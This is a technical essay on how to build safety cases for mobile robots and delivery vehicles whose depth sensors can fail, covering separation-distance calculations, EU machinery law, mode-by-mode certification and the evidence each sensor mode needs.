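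Suppose the parcel robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so braking takes 1 second. The scanner and the safety controller respond in 0.2 seconds. The allowances below are illustrative. The last column replaces the scanner with a stereo camera and a neural network that must detect a person in three more frames, at ten frames per second, before it reacts.

| Term | Laser scanner | Stereo camera and network |
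|---|---|---|
| Total time *T* | 1.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Person's approach, *K* × *T* | 1.92 m | 2.40 m |
| Robot's own travel, *S_M* | 0.70 m | 1.00 m |
| Reaching allowance, *D_DS* | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
| Uncertainty, *Z* | 0.10 m | 0.40 m |
| Separation distance, *S* | 3.57 m | 4.65 m |

Each tenth of a second of extra delay adds 26 centimetres to the required separation, because the person and the robot are both moving. *Z* is larger because of the geometry of stereo vision. With a focal length of 600 pixels and lenses 5 centimetres apart, a matching error of half a pixel can make a person at 4.25 metres appear to be almost 4.6 metres away. Together the changes add more than a metre to the separation, which matters in an aisle three metres wide.

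The formula assumes that the sensor detects the person. Suppose the robot meets ten people an hour and the maker wants no more than one miss per million hours, to match the limit for PL d. The robot can then miss at most one person in ten million. If the network overlooked a person in one frame out of ten, and the frames were independent, it would miss the same person seven times in a row with that probability. Allowing for those seven frames would add 0.7 seconds to the response time and 1.8 metres to the separation distance. But the frames aren't independent, and a person whose black trousers blend into a black rack can stay undetected in every frame, however long the separation distance is.

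### Where the scanner is not enough

The separate scanner protects people only in the plane it scans. A scanner 20 centimetres above the floor detects the legs of a table but not the top, and a ladder but not the person reaching down from it. The maker can rely on the vision system to avoid an overhanging shelf if hitting it would only dent the robot, but can't rely on it to protect a person leaning over a workbench if a tall robot could crush them.

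Reaching in causes the same difficulty at a fixed robot cell. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 bases the reaching allowance on whether a person can reach over, through or under the detection zone. If a cell takes 0.5 seconds to stop, a hand moving at 2 metres per second needs 1 metre of separation before any allowance is added. Pilz notes that when this distance is more than half a metre, the calculation may use walking speed instead, which gives 0.8 metres. A scanner near the floor detects the feet but not the hand, so the designer has to assume that an arm already extends past the feet.

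A mobile robot with an arm needs a larger field because the arm also moves. If the arm can extend 0.8 metres beyond the base, the parcel robot's field has to reach about 4.4 metres from the base instead of 3.6, and the arm's speed adds to that. In a busy aisle someone would nearly always be inside the field, so the robot would hardly ever work. Makers can keep the arm folded while the base moves, or limit the arm's speed and force so that contact does no harm. Otherwise they need a sensor that measures in three dimensions, and perhaps one that can tell a person from a shelf.

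A flat scanning plane fails outdoors. If the scanner is 20 centimetres above the ground and its field is 3.57 metres long, a ramp rising at a little over 3 degrees meets the beam inside the field and stops the robot. Long grass and heavy rain could do the same. A pavement robot that stopped for all of them would be useless, so its maker is under pressure to let a learned system decide which detections to ignore. If the maker does this, the learned system becomes part of the safety function.

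Humanoids lack the simple safe state that the whole design depends on. A wheeled robot stops when its motors are cut, but a walking robot falls over. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall can hit anyone within roughly that distance, so the separation distance would have to grow by a similar amount. Alternatively, the motors could keep running while the robot steps into a stable posture. Its balance controller and its perception of the floor would then become safety functions, and losing depth data halfway down a flight of stairs would be a hazard.

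ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, covers both conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment and safety functions that use AI themselves. Indoor wheeled robots mostly use conventional safety functions. Humanoids would probably need some AI in theirs to work among people, but makers can still fence them off instead.

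### Depth cameras as safety sensors

A depth camera covers the space above the scanner's plane, but glass, mirrors, dark cloth and sunlight can all leave holes or false distances in its data, which is a serious problem for a stopping function. The designer has to decide how the robot should treat missing pixels. If it treats them as obstacles, it will stop at glass doors and black pallets, but if it treats them as free space, it may drive into someone in dark clothes.

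Distance makes this harder for cameras that supply their own light. The light returning from a small patch of cloth falls with the square of the distance, so cloth that reflects 2 percent of the light at 2 metres gives about the same signal as a surface that reflects 18 percent at 6 metres. A sensor that can map a warehouse out to 6 metres may therefore be fit to protect people only out to 2 metres. Under the IEC draft, a sensor can have a safety-related zone, where its detection claim holds, inside a larger sensing zone that also serves automation. Depth data from beyond the safety-related zone can be optional even if data from within it is required.

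The part of the IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) on sensor technologies gives guidance on choosing test materials that represent people for each kind of sensor, and on how nearby objects interfere with detection. A test with a light-coloured dummy is weak evidence of how well a time-of-flight camera detects people, and a stereo camera needs to be tested against a plain wall.

SICK (2023) introduced the safeVisionary2, which it describes as the first 3D time-of-flight camera with Performance Level c (PL c). The camera has a safety range of 2 metres and up to four switchable fields, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *SafeVisionary2* (2023). It is intended to supplement a laser scanner, and Motion and Mechatronics' *Sick Safer 3D Sensor Intelligence* (2023) describes it detecting obstacles above the scanner's plane.

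PL c is one level below what ISO 3691-4 requires for detecting people in the path, so this camera could not replace the scanner on the parcel robot. Its 2-metre range would also limit the robot to about 0.4 metres per second when a person walks towards it, assuming the same response time, braking and allowances as the laser scanner in the example. The robot could approach a stationary tabletop at about 1.8 metres per second, with only the 10-centimetre allowance for uncertainty. The camera therefore seems well suited to detecting overhanging objects but poorly suited to detecting people who walk into the robot's path.

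Pepperl+Fuchs offers radar and ultrasonic sensors for outdoor vehicles, and claims PL c or SIL 1 for a single sensor with a fail-safe controller, and PL d or SIL 2 for two channels. The second channel guards against a broken sensor. If both channels use the same kind of sensor, both will probably miss an object that reflects too little radar or sound. This is a common-cause failure that the higher safety level doesn't remove.

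The SR-1 from Sensory Robotics uses 3D time-of-flight sensing to create a safety zone around a fixed industrial robot. It slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it if the person gets too close, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026). Besides the label "UL-certified", a buyer's safety case needs the performance level, the function it applies to, and the range, lighting and clothing for which it holds.

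### The European Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms. The regulation excludes motor vehicles subject to type-approval rules, so it would cover the parcel robot and probably a pavement robot, but not a delivery vehicle with road approval.

Autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. Fencing is therefore a legal way to deploy a humanoid without certifying its perception. The regulation's general rules are harder to meet for a humanoid that works in the open, because machinery must be stable enough not to overturn during any action, and no moving part may fall.

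For optional inputs, the rules on protective devices matter most. These devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command", and the "absence or failure of one of their components" must prevent starting or stop the moving parts. If the depth sensor is a component of the device that protects people, losing it must stop the robot. A road vehicle's maker can plan for the vehicle to continue slowly on cameras alone, but this wording seems to rule that out for a robot whose protective device includes depth. A robot maker could try to define two devices, one using cameras alone at low speeds and one using cameras and depth at higher speeds, and argue that each is complete. The maker would then need full evidence for both, so keeping depth out of the protective device is much easier.

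Under the rules on remote supervision, a supervisor may stop or start the robot, or move it to a safe position, only while the protective devices are operational. Read literally, this rules out even a remote stop after a sensor failure, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend. But it does seem to prohibit driving the robot out of an aisle by remote control once its safety sensor has failed, so someone has to walk over to it.

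According to a European Parliament summary, the regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, as well as machinery with such systems built in. A network that only finds parcels is outside this rule, which gives makers another reason to keep the laser scanner for safety.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is unsettled. Intertek (2025), a certification company, takes it to cover most trained models, including those that have stopped learning, because their behaviour emerged from training and is hard to predict. On this reading, nearly every person detector that uses machine learning needs outside assessment.

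The regulation's wording partly supports a narrower reading. It requires makers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its lifecycle, and to block dangerous changes to settings "during the learning phase". Both provisions make most sense for machines that change after sale, and a network with frozen weights doesn't. Intertek also sells assessments, so it benefits from the broad reading. Still, a frozen network can miss people for reasons that nobody can find by inspecting its code, and that risk is probably why the category exists. A maker with a frozen detector would be prudent to plan for outside assessment until the authorities settle the point.

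The control system of autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year. If the record included the state of each sensor, the maker could produce the separate figures for each input mode that in-service monitoring requires.

The AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, instead requires the Commission to write those requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the machinery requirements still apply in full in the meantime, and that manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

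Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning, because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards once did. A stronger objection than the delay is that nobody yet knows how closely the Commission's text will follow the original. The delay itself is a weak objection, since the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for products to August 2028. Until the Commission's text appears, a maker who wants a learned depth system to protect people directly will face an outside assessor from January 2027, with no harmonised machinery standard that specifies how much evidence is enough.

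## Should the safety case cover the system with the input, without it, or both?

This question doesn't arise for the indoor parcel robot because its laser scanner protects people whether or not the depth sensor works. The delivery vehicle has no such scanner, and its braking for pedestrians depends on the network that uses depth. The vehicle's maker can write the safety case in four ways.

| Strategy | Claim about the delivery vehicle | When depth fails |
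|---|---|---|
| With depth only | Safe while the depth sensor works | It has left its ODD and stops |
| Without depth only | Safe on cameras alone, and depth never makes it less safe | It drives on unchanged |
| Average | Safe enough over the expected mix of driving with and without depth | It drives on, and the average includes the extra risk |
| Mode by mode | Safe in each input mode, within that mode's limits | It switches to the limits for cameras alone |

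Suppose the vehicle reliably detects people at 25 metres with depth input, but with cameras alone only at 15 metres by day and 10 at night. If its reaction time is 0.5 seconds and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can stop within those distances from about 48, 36 and 28 km/h respectively. These speeds don't allow for the time it takes to notice a failed sensor.

### Certifying only with the input

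If the safety case covers only the system with depth input, the maker makes a working depth sensor a condition of the operational design domain (ODD) and tests the vehicle with depth. The performance evidence is simple to collect, but it doesn't show how the vehicle behaves after the sensor fails.

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses a safety requirement as a contract. For every input *i* that satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output of the system *M* must satisfy the guarantees *G*:

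A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

If the contract assumes that depth works, a frame without depth fulfils it even if the vehicle misses every pedestrian, because an implication with a false premise is true. Burton notes that developers must also argue that the assumptions are valid and stay true in operation, but his paper doesn't cover those arguments. Making them takes most of the effort when the sensor is optional.

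When a vehicle loses its depth data, it has to operate without it for at least as long as it takes to detect the loss and stop. From 48 km/h, this takes about 3 seconds and 22 metres if the vehicle detects the loss within 0.3 seconds and then brakes fully. The maker therefore has to show that the monitor detects the loss and that the vehicle can stop safely using its cameras and the last good depth data.

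"Working" also needs a definition that the vehicle can check, such as valid distances for at least 90 percent of the area ahead in the last 100 milliseconds. A false depth map can pass that check, and the vehicle then keeps driving in conditions that the safety evidence doesn't cover.

The main weakness is the number of stops. Suppose each vehicle loses depth once in 200 hours, counting mud and false alarms. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would stop 50 times a day, often in a traffic lane. The maker could reduce the stops by making the monitor less sensitive, but that would increase the losses the monitor misses.

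The best argument for stopping when depth is lost is that 3 seconds of braking without depth need much less evidence than an hour of driving without it. If depth is lost once every 200 hours, the vehicle spends only one second in 240,000 braking without it. This may be the cheapest strategy for a small fleet on slow streets with staff nearby, but it suits a motorway much less.

### Certifying without the input

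The maker can show that the vehicle meets every requirement on cameras alone, and claim no safety credit for the depth input. If the full version and the cheaper one without depth input use the same camera network, one set of tests covers both. If the depth input is lost, the vehicle then needs no new speed limit, because it never drove faster than its cameras allowed.

Leaving the depth sensor out of the safety case wastes the safety it adds. Suppose the vehicle may miss at most one person in 100,000 at night, and tests show that it misses one in 20,000 with cameras alone and one in 500,000 with depth. With depth it is five times better than required, but a safety case that ignores depth fails, so the vehicle can't drive at night. A maker that sells vehicles only for daytime use has a reason to remove the sensor, because it adds cost and doesn't help with approval. People would then be less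 safe in daytime tunnels and heavy rain, where the cameras are also weak.

A safety case that claims no credit for depth still needs to examine it, because a false depth map can do more harm than a missing one.

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a report for the UK Department for Transport on low-speed automated vehicles, takes a similar position on wireless data, another input that may benefit a vehicle. It recommends that a vehicle using such data must stay safe if the signals are lost or corrupted. Corruption matters as much as loss because a vehicle can pass a test for missing data and still obey a false message.

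The maker can run a separate camera-only network alongside the fused one and have the vehicle brake if either detects a person. False depth data then can't make the vehicle miss anyone whom the camera-only network detects, although it can still cause unnecessary braking. This guarantee fails if depth affects the camera-only network's results by another route, for example if the fused network uses so much computing time that the camera-only network runs late, or if later software averages the two networks' distance estimates.

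An optional input still provides its benefit when the safety case doesn't count it, which is the best reply to the objection that leaving it out is wasteful. A vehicle that drives at 36 km/h by day and detects people at 25 metres has 10 metres more detection range than it needs. This approach works well when the input has little to do with the safety function, as in the parcel robot, and the remaining sensors are good enough. It works badly when the vehicle is only useful at speeds or in conditions that require depth data.

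### Certifying the average over expected use

A maker might prefer to claim that the vehicle is safe enough overall, counting its hours with and without depth in the proportions it expects. Burton's acceptance criterion has this form. Because nobody can prove the contract for every input, he requires that the guarantees hold with at least a set probability across the inputs that satisfy the assumptions:

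P(G | A) ≥ AC

*AC* is the lowest acceptable probability. Inputs are weighted by how often they occur in the ODD, so a rare input mode has little effect on the result. The vehicle could meet the criterion while failing to detect most pedestrians in camera-only mode, if it used that mode rarely enough.

The share of time without depth is also uncertain, because it depends on the weather, the age of the sensors and how quickly the operator repairs them. Burton points out that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as automated driving. HORIBA MIRA distinguishes the ODD, which the designers intend, from the "target operating domain", where an operator actually uses the vehicle. It would not accept tests in Greenwich and Coventry as approval for a route in Milton Keynes that the vehicle has never driven. Similarly, an average measured on clean streets would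 be poor evidence for a route past a quarry, where dust might blind the lidar every afternoon.

An average also gives the maker a poor incentive, because slightly improving the depth mode may raise it more than repairing a camera-only mode that hardly works.

The best reply is that the total number of people hurt matters most. HORIBA MIRA would let makers argue from a "positive risk balance", which compares the overall risk with that of human driving. If a vehicle prevents many injuries with depth and causes a few without it, banning it would leave more people injured. This is a good reason to include the overall risk in the safety case, but the case should also cover the mode without depth, because the maker controls how the vehicle behaves in that mode and can often slow or stop it. If a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for each mode as well as for the average, the maker needs evidence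 for each mode. Burton allows for such minimums, since his possible guarantees include an equal distribution of errors across classes of input.

### Certifying each input mode

In a mode-by-mode case, each mode has its own ODD, speed limit and evidence. The vehicle may drive at up to 48 km/h with valid depth, and on cameras alone at up to 36 km/h by day or 28 km/h at night.

The maker needs a way to connect a crash target for the whole vehicle with test results for a network. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, build this connection by splitting the risk into parts. For each hazard, such as approaching a stopped car, they multiply three quantities:

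crash risk = crash rate × misperception rate × exposure

Exposure is how often the situation occurs, the misperception rate is how often the detector then makes a dangerous sequence of errors, and the crash rate is how often such a sequence ends in a crash. The total is the sum over all hazards, plus an allowance for hazards that nobody listed. They then split the misperception rate again by condition:

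misperception rate = Σ P(errors | condition) × P(condition)

The conditions must not overlap, and together they must cover every case.

The example is a lidar detector that processes ten frames per second on a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car's tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row, and in simulation, interrupting the braking for another five frames could cause a crash, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 percent of ordinary frames and 4.5 percent of crowded ones.

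Crowded scenes contributed 89 percent of the calculated limit on the misperception rate, even though the detector did slightly better in them. The test data contained only 67 crowded frames, so the possible error in the detector's measured performance on them was large, and requiring 14 misses magnified it. A rarely tested camera-only mode could likewise account for most of the calculated limit in the delivery vehicle's safety case, even if its true miss rate were acceptable.

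The result illustrates the method but does not show that the detector is safe. The limit is roughly one crash in 10,000 approaches, or one every 5,000 kilometres if there is an approach every 500 metres. It is pessimistic because it counts every set of 14 misses as a crash, but optimistic because it treats the misses as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it.

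The conditions Salay and colleagues consider, such as crowding or rain, affect only perception. An input mode also changes how the vehicle drives, since a slower vehicle meets fewer situations in which it can't stop. So the delivery vehicle's maker should split the risk by input mode first, then estimate all three quantities for each mode. Salay and colleagues also assume that every other component works, and note that the calculation would have to include camera failure as an additional cause of crashes.

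The actual state of the depth input and the mode in which the software is running can differ.

| Actual state of depth | Software in depth mode | Software in camera-only mode |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The depth-mode evidence applies | The camera-only evidence applies, and the vehicle is slower than necessary |
| Absent or degraded | Silent loss at up to 48 km/h | The camera-only evidence applies |
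| Wrong | Silent, and possibly worse than no depth | The camera-only evidence applies if the network no longer receives the false map |

Tests of the two modes leave out the two dangerous cells in the middle column, so the safety case needs a claim about how often the vehicle is in them. The full argument could look like this:

The delivery vehicle is acceptably safe on its routes, whatever the state of its depth input.

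- Depth mode: with valid depth, the vehicle stays below its limit for missed people at up to 48 km/h.
  - Test results with depth, by light, weather and distance
  - Test results with imperfect depth that the monitor still accepts
- Camera-only mode: without depth, it stays below the same limit at up to 36 km/h by day and 28 km/h at night.
  - Test results with the same filler that the vehicle puts in place of depth
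  - Test results in the conditions that tend to cause the loss, such as spray
- Stopping mode: it can stop safely from either mode, including when a camera fails.
- Mode detection: the software runs in a mode that the inputs justify.
  - Measured delays and misses for absent, degraded and wrong depth
  - An estimate of the time spent in a silent loss, and of the risk during that time
- Transitions: the vehicle can change mode safely at any point of a trip.
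  - Speed is low enough in depth mode to allow for the loss
  - The vehicle begins a crossing only if it could finish on cameras alone
  - A flickering sensor can't cause repeated switching
- Completeness: every combination of inputs belongs to one of these modes.
  - An analysis of sensor, power, clock and software failures
  - A rule that any unlisted combination leads to stopping mode
  - Records from vehicles in use

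The "with depth only" strategy uses the same tree without the camera-only branch, but the maker still needs the branches for stopping, detection and transitions. The "without depth only" strategy keeps the camera-only branch and replaces most of the others with a claim that depth can't interfere. The choice therefore depends partly on which branches take the least work to support.

The main weaknesses of the mode-by-mode strategy are that it requires a lot of evidence and depends on detecting the mode correctly. The first matters less for the maker of the delivery vehicle, which needs much of the evidence anyway because it sells a version without depth input. A lower speed limit also makes the camera-only branch easier to support.

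A more basic objection applies to every strategy that relies on a learned detector. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) argue that there is no sure way to produce hard evidence that a neural network will behave as intended in every situation, and conclude that safety concepts typically have to shift responsibility from the learned part to simpler channels. That works for the parcel robot. A vehicle that must tell a pedestrian from a roadside bush has fewer simple channels available, though it can still use one for objects directly in its path.

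### Detection, transitions and completeness

The sensor losses that a mode monitor misses can matter much more than how quickly it detects the others. Suppose the vehicle loses depth once in 200 hours. If the monitor always notices within 0.3 seconds, the vehicle spends about 0.4 parts per million of its time with an undetected loss. If the monitor misses one loss in a hundred, and each missed loss lasts five hours until someone inspects the vehicle, the share is 250 parts per million, about 600 times as much. A faster monitor wouldn't reduce this share. The maker would do better to add an independent check or inspect the sensor several times a day.

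Transitions need their own claim because a vehicle can be safe in both modes but unsafe while switching between them. If it loses the input and slows from 48 to 36 km/h at 2 metres per second squared, it drives too fast for its cameras for nearly 2 seconds. If the input is lost once every 200 hours, the vehicle is driving too fast for about one second in 360,000. If a loose connector fails once a minute, it is driving too fast about 3 percent of the time. The safety case therefore has to limit how often transitions happen as well as the risk in each one.

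All the affected software also has to switch together. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) studies systems in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a complex one. Each component has a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees. When one component breaks its contract, others may break theirs, so the paper introduces coordinated switching. In its example, a rover returns to the last power station when its battery runs low, which requires the mission planner and the navigation software to switch together. The delivery vehicle would have the same problem if its perception software switched to cameras alone while the planner still assumed a range of 25 metres.

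Completeness is the hardest claim to test, because people can only test for failures they have thought of. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommend listing "defeaters", reasons why a claim might not hold, such as an incomplete list of hazards. They distinguish defeaters that contradict a claim from those that undermine the evidence for it. A recording of the vehicle staying in depth mode with a frozen lidar would directly contradict the detection claim. Discovering that the camera-only tests had used a different filler from the vehicle's would undermine the evidence that camera-only mode is safe, without showing that it is unsafe.

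One template for a safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. One guard is not enough, since a health guard would not detect a reflection from a shopfront. Each guard needs its own evidence, and the safety case must justify the claim that together they cover the important failures.

Salay and colleagues suggest a numerical allowance for unlisted hazards. A set of crash scenarios compiled for NHTSA covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes between light vehicles and other road users or objects, so the remaining 0.6 percent could serve as a starting point. The figure can't show that a list of input modes is complete, because the crashes involved human drivers and so don't include sensor failures such as a frozen lidar.

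A more suitable method starts from what the vehicle must be able to do. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use an "ability graph", which links each ability, such as detecting an obstacle, to the conditions it depends on. If the delivery vehicle's maker added the sensors to such a graph, the graph might show that depth also helps the vehicle find its position or judge the height of a kerb. When it lost depth, the vehicle would then need limits that a list based only on detecting people would omit.

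### What AMLAS contributes

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, describes a widely used method for producing evidence about the network itself. The method has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the safety argument, and developers can return to earlier stages if they find a problem in a later one.

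Optional inputs come up in the first stage, where the developers describe the component, the system around it and the environment. The guidance gives the example of a network that screens X-ray images for cancer. Its performance may vary with the type and configuration of the X-ray machine, so the developers must define which ones are allowed. A camera with depth and a camera without it are likewise two configurations, but the delivery vehicle can switch between them in traffic, whereas a hospital doesn't normally change machines during a scan.

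The second stage turns requirements for the system into requirements for the network. In the guidance's example, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing when it is 50 metres away. One resulting requirement is that the network's bounding boxes be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. For the delivery vehicle, the distance would depend on the speed in each mode, so a single network would have two sets of requirements and two sets of test data. If verification showed that the network couldn't detect people at 15 metres without depth, the maker could retrain it or lower the camera-only speed limit.

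AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component and explicitly takes the system's safety requirements as given. It can therefore supply the evidence for the depth and camera-only branches, but mostly not for mode detection, transitions or the speed limits. A maker could follow every stage using only data that includes depth and produce a sound argument for depth mode but none for camera-only mode.

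The guidance also notes that redundancy from components without machine learning may reduce the burden on the network. As a compromise, the maker could claim credit for a simple rule that brakes when the depth sensor measures any large object in the vehicle's path, without claiming that the fused network is better with depth. The rule would still need its own evidence, including for dark clothing and glass.

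### When the modes multiply

With one optional sensor there are two input modes. With *n* sensors that can each work or fail, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and counting "degraded" as a third state makes 3ⁿ. The nuScenes cars have twelve sensors, which gives 4,096 combinations with two states and over half a million with three. Nobody can test a person detector separately in each combination.

Testing the weakest combination of inputs in a group doesn't show that the others perform at least as well, because a learned network can do worse with more data. If its developers hid either all of the radars or none of them during training, the network might do worse with only four of its radars working than with none, because it has never processed a partial set.

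The vehicle can make the shortcut valid by discarding data. If one radar fails, it ignores all five and runs exactly as it did in the tests without radar. If it treats the lidar the same way and stops when any camera fails, it has four driving modes plus the stopping mode. However, it loses useful data from the four working radars. The vehicle can also ignore a degraded lidar below a set quality, but this is sensible only if the network works well without lidar. BEVFusion did much better with a tenth of its lidar points than with none.

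Grouping by task wastes less. A broken rear radar may not affect driving forwards, so the vehicle could continue normally but not reverse into a parking space. HORIBA MIRA expects a vehicle to have several definitions each of its ODD, possible manoeuvres and required equipment, which the maker can combine for degraded operation. Each task then needs evidence only for the sensors it uses. This again depends on the design, because the rear radar might affect what the vehicle detects in front if a network fuses all twelve sensors.

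A maker could also let the vehicle keep driving with one failed sensor and stop if more fail. With twelve sensors, that leaves 13 driving modes, and the stopping mode has to handle the other 4,083 combinations of working and failed sensors. It should therefore need as few sensors as possible. Double failures still matter because one splash of mud can cover several sensors.

### Guarantees that depend on conditions checked while driving

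Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, express a mode-by-mode argument in a form that the vehicle's software can evaluate. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them for machines from different makers that have to work together. Experts review and certify all the variants before the system is sold. Each variant has a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions, which the system checks during operation. Schneider lists sensor failures and weather that shortens the vision range among the changes that make it difficult to certify a system entirely during development.

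Each condition is either a "demand" or "runtime evidence". A demand is something another component must guarantee, such as a camera image of a certain quality. Runtime evidence is the result of a check, such as whether it is daylight. The certificate combines these conditions using "and" and "or", so a small computer can evaluate it quickly. The system starts from the individual components, works out which guarantees currently hold, and uses the best one.

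One worked example from farming includes an optional sensor. A baler controls the speed and steering of a tractor from another manufacturer, and the farmer can add a scanner that measures the row of cut crop ahead. The certificate has a high guarantee that allows full automation, a middle one that allows it only in certain areas, and a default that always holds but allows very little, with no automatic steering. A certificate for the delivery vehicle could look like this:

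| Guarantee | Conditions | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Detects people at 25 metres | Depth on time and complete, depth aligned with cameras, cameras clear | 48 km/h |
| Detects people at 15 metres | Cameras clear, daylight, filler in place of depth | 36 km/h |
| Detects people at 10 metres | Cameras clear, headlights working, filler in place of depth | 28 km/h |
| Brakes to a stop in its lane | None | None: the vehicle stops |

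The last row has no conditions, so the vehicle can always fall back on it. The brakes must therefore work without any of the sensors listed above.

Schneider and colleagues see the advantage as better performance. A system that tracks its current abilities doesn't always have to assume the worst case, as the delivery vehicle would if its maker ignored depth. They also want the system to assess the risk of its current situation, so that it could react differently to the same sensor fault in an empty street than beside a school.

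A certificate can be wrong if its checks miss a fault. For example, a mirror can produce false distances in a depth map that still meets the condition "depth complete and aligned", and the software would then grant the highest guarantee. The conditions are also yes or no, while the quality of a depth map changes gradually, so the maker has to choose a threshold and show that the vehicle still detects people at 25 metres with depth just good enough to pass it.

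### The minimum equipment list

Aviation already permits degraded operation. American airlines have had minimum equipment lists since 1953, after the regulator decided that an aircraft could stay safe even if some of the equipment it was certified with wasn't working. A list states which equipment may be out of order at take-off and under what restrictions. For example, an airliner with a broken weather radar can generally depart if no thunderstorms are expected along its route. Operators typically have to repair the broken equipment within a fixed time, often 3, 10 or 120 days.

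The approval is specific to the operator and the aircraft. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), its guidance for airlines and similar operators, allows use of a minimum equipment list only with formal authorization. Under the general operating rules in the US federal regulations (eCFR), the list and the letter of authorization together count as a supplemental type certificate for the aircraft, so the FAA treats operation with broken equipment as a change to what it certified.

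A rule reproduced in Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded* excludes from the list equipment that the aircraft's certification requires and that is essential for safe operation under all conditions. On the delivery vehicle, this would exclude the front cameras, but the depth sensor could be listed with the restriction "36 km/h, daylight only, repair within three days". HORIBA MIRA uses the term for automated vehicles, but its list contains the subsystems that must be free of faults in a given mode.

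The repair deadline is worth copying. Without one, an operator could run a vehicle on cameras alone for months, and a mode the maker tested as a short-term fallback would become normal use. The maker's estimate of how often the vehicle drives without depth would then be wrong.

The comparison with aircraft equipment fails for learned perception. A broken weather radar doesn't change what the altimeter measures, so engineers can usually judge the remaining equipment separately. In a fused network, removing one input can keep the network from using another. When BEVFusion lost its lidar, for example, it could hardly use its cameras. The maker can therefore list depth as optional only after testing the network without it.

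A mechanic also knows that the weather radar is broken, switches it off and labels it. The delivery vehicle may not detect that its sensor is faulty, and the sensor may still be sending false distances to the network. An approved list for the vehicle would need software that does the mechanic's job by blocking all data from any sensor the monitor has rejected.

The timing also differs. The minimum equipment list governs take-off, when the crew can wait or cancel the flight. If equipment fails in the air, pilots follow separate approved procedures, and they can look out of the window or ask air traffic control for help. The delivery vehicle has to change mode within a fraction of a second while moving, with nobody on board. The list is therefore a precedent for the depth and camera-only branches of the argument, but not for the transition between them.

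Replacing an aircraft's radio doesn't normally change how well it flies without weather radar, but retraining the delivery vehicle's network to recognise scooters better could make it worse at detecting people without depth data. In Salay and colleagues' argument, the structure and test sets stay the same when the detector changes, and only the measured error rates need updating. For the delivery vehicle, that means repeating the camera-only tests after every retraining, even one meant to improve only the use of depth.

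## How much test evidence does each mode need?

In a mode-by-mode safety case, each mode's speed limit depends on a claim about how rarely the vehicle fails to detect a person in that mode. Test hours support these claims, but those hours are hardest to collect for the modes the vehicle rarely uses.

### Adding up the risk

Let *w* be the share of its operating hours that the vehicle spends in a mode, and *r* the number of dangerous misses per hour in that mode. A dangerous miss is a failure to detect a person in time to avoid hitting them. The overall rate is the sum over all modes:

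R = Σ w × r

Suppose the delivery vehicle's target is one dangerous miss per million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The numbers here are illustrative. Depth is present for 99 percent of the hours, with 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, and absent for 1 percent, with 10⁻⁵:

R = 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

The average risk is a fifth of the target, but the risk in the mode without depth is ten times the target, and that mode accounts for half of the total risk in only 1 percent of the hours.

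A single rate for the hours without depth also combines hours when the vehicle has detected the loss with hours when it hasn't. Suppose that in 90 percent of those hours the monitor has detected the loss and the vehicle has slowed enough to bring the rate of missed people back to 10⁻⁷ per hour. In the other 10 percent, the loss is undetected and the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour.

| Depth input | Share of hours | Dangerous misses per hour | Contribution to the total |
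|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 99% | 10⁻⁷ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Lost and detected | 0.9% | 10⁻⁷ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Lost silently | 0.1% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| All hours | 100% | | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is the same as before, but the way to lower it is different. With the single rate, halving the camera-only miss rate would lower the total by a quarter. In the table, halving the rate for detected losses would change almost nothing, so the maker has to shorten the time that losses go undetected.

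A high rate for silent losses is plausible. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that corrupted inputs lower the panoptic quality of leading fusion networks by 5 to 16 points. Panoptic quality is a score for labelling a scene by class and by individual object.

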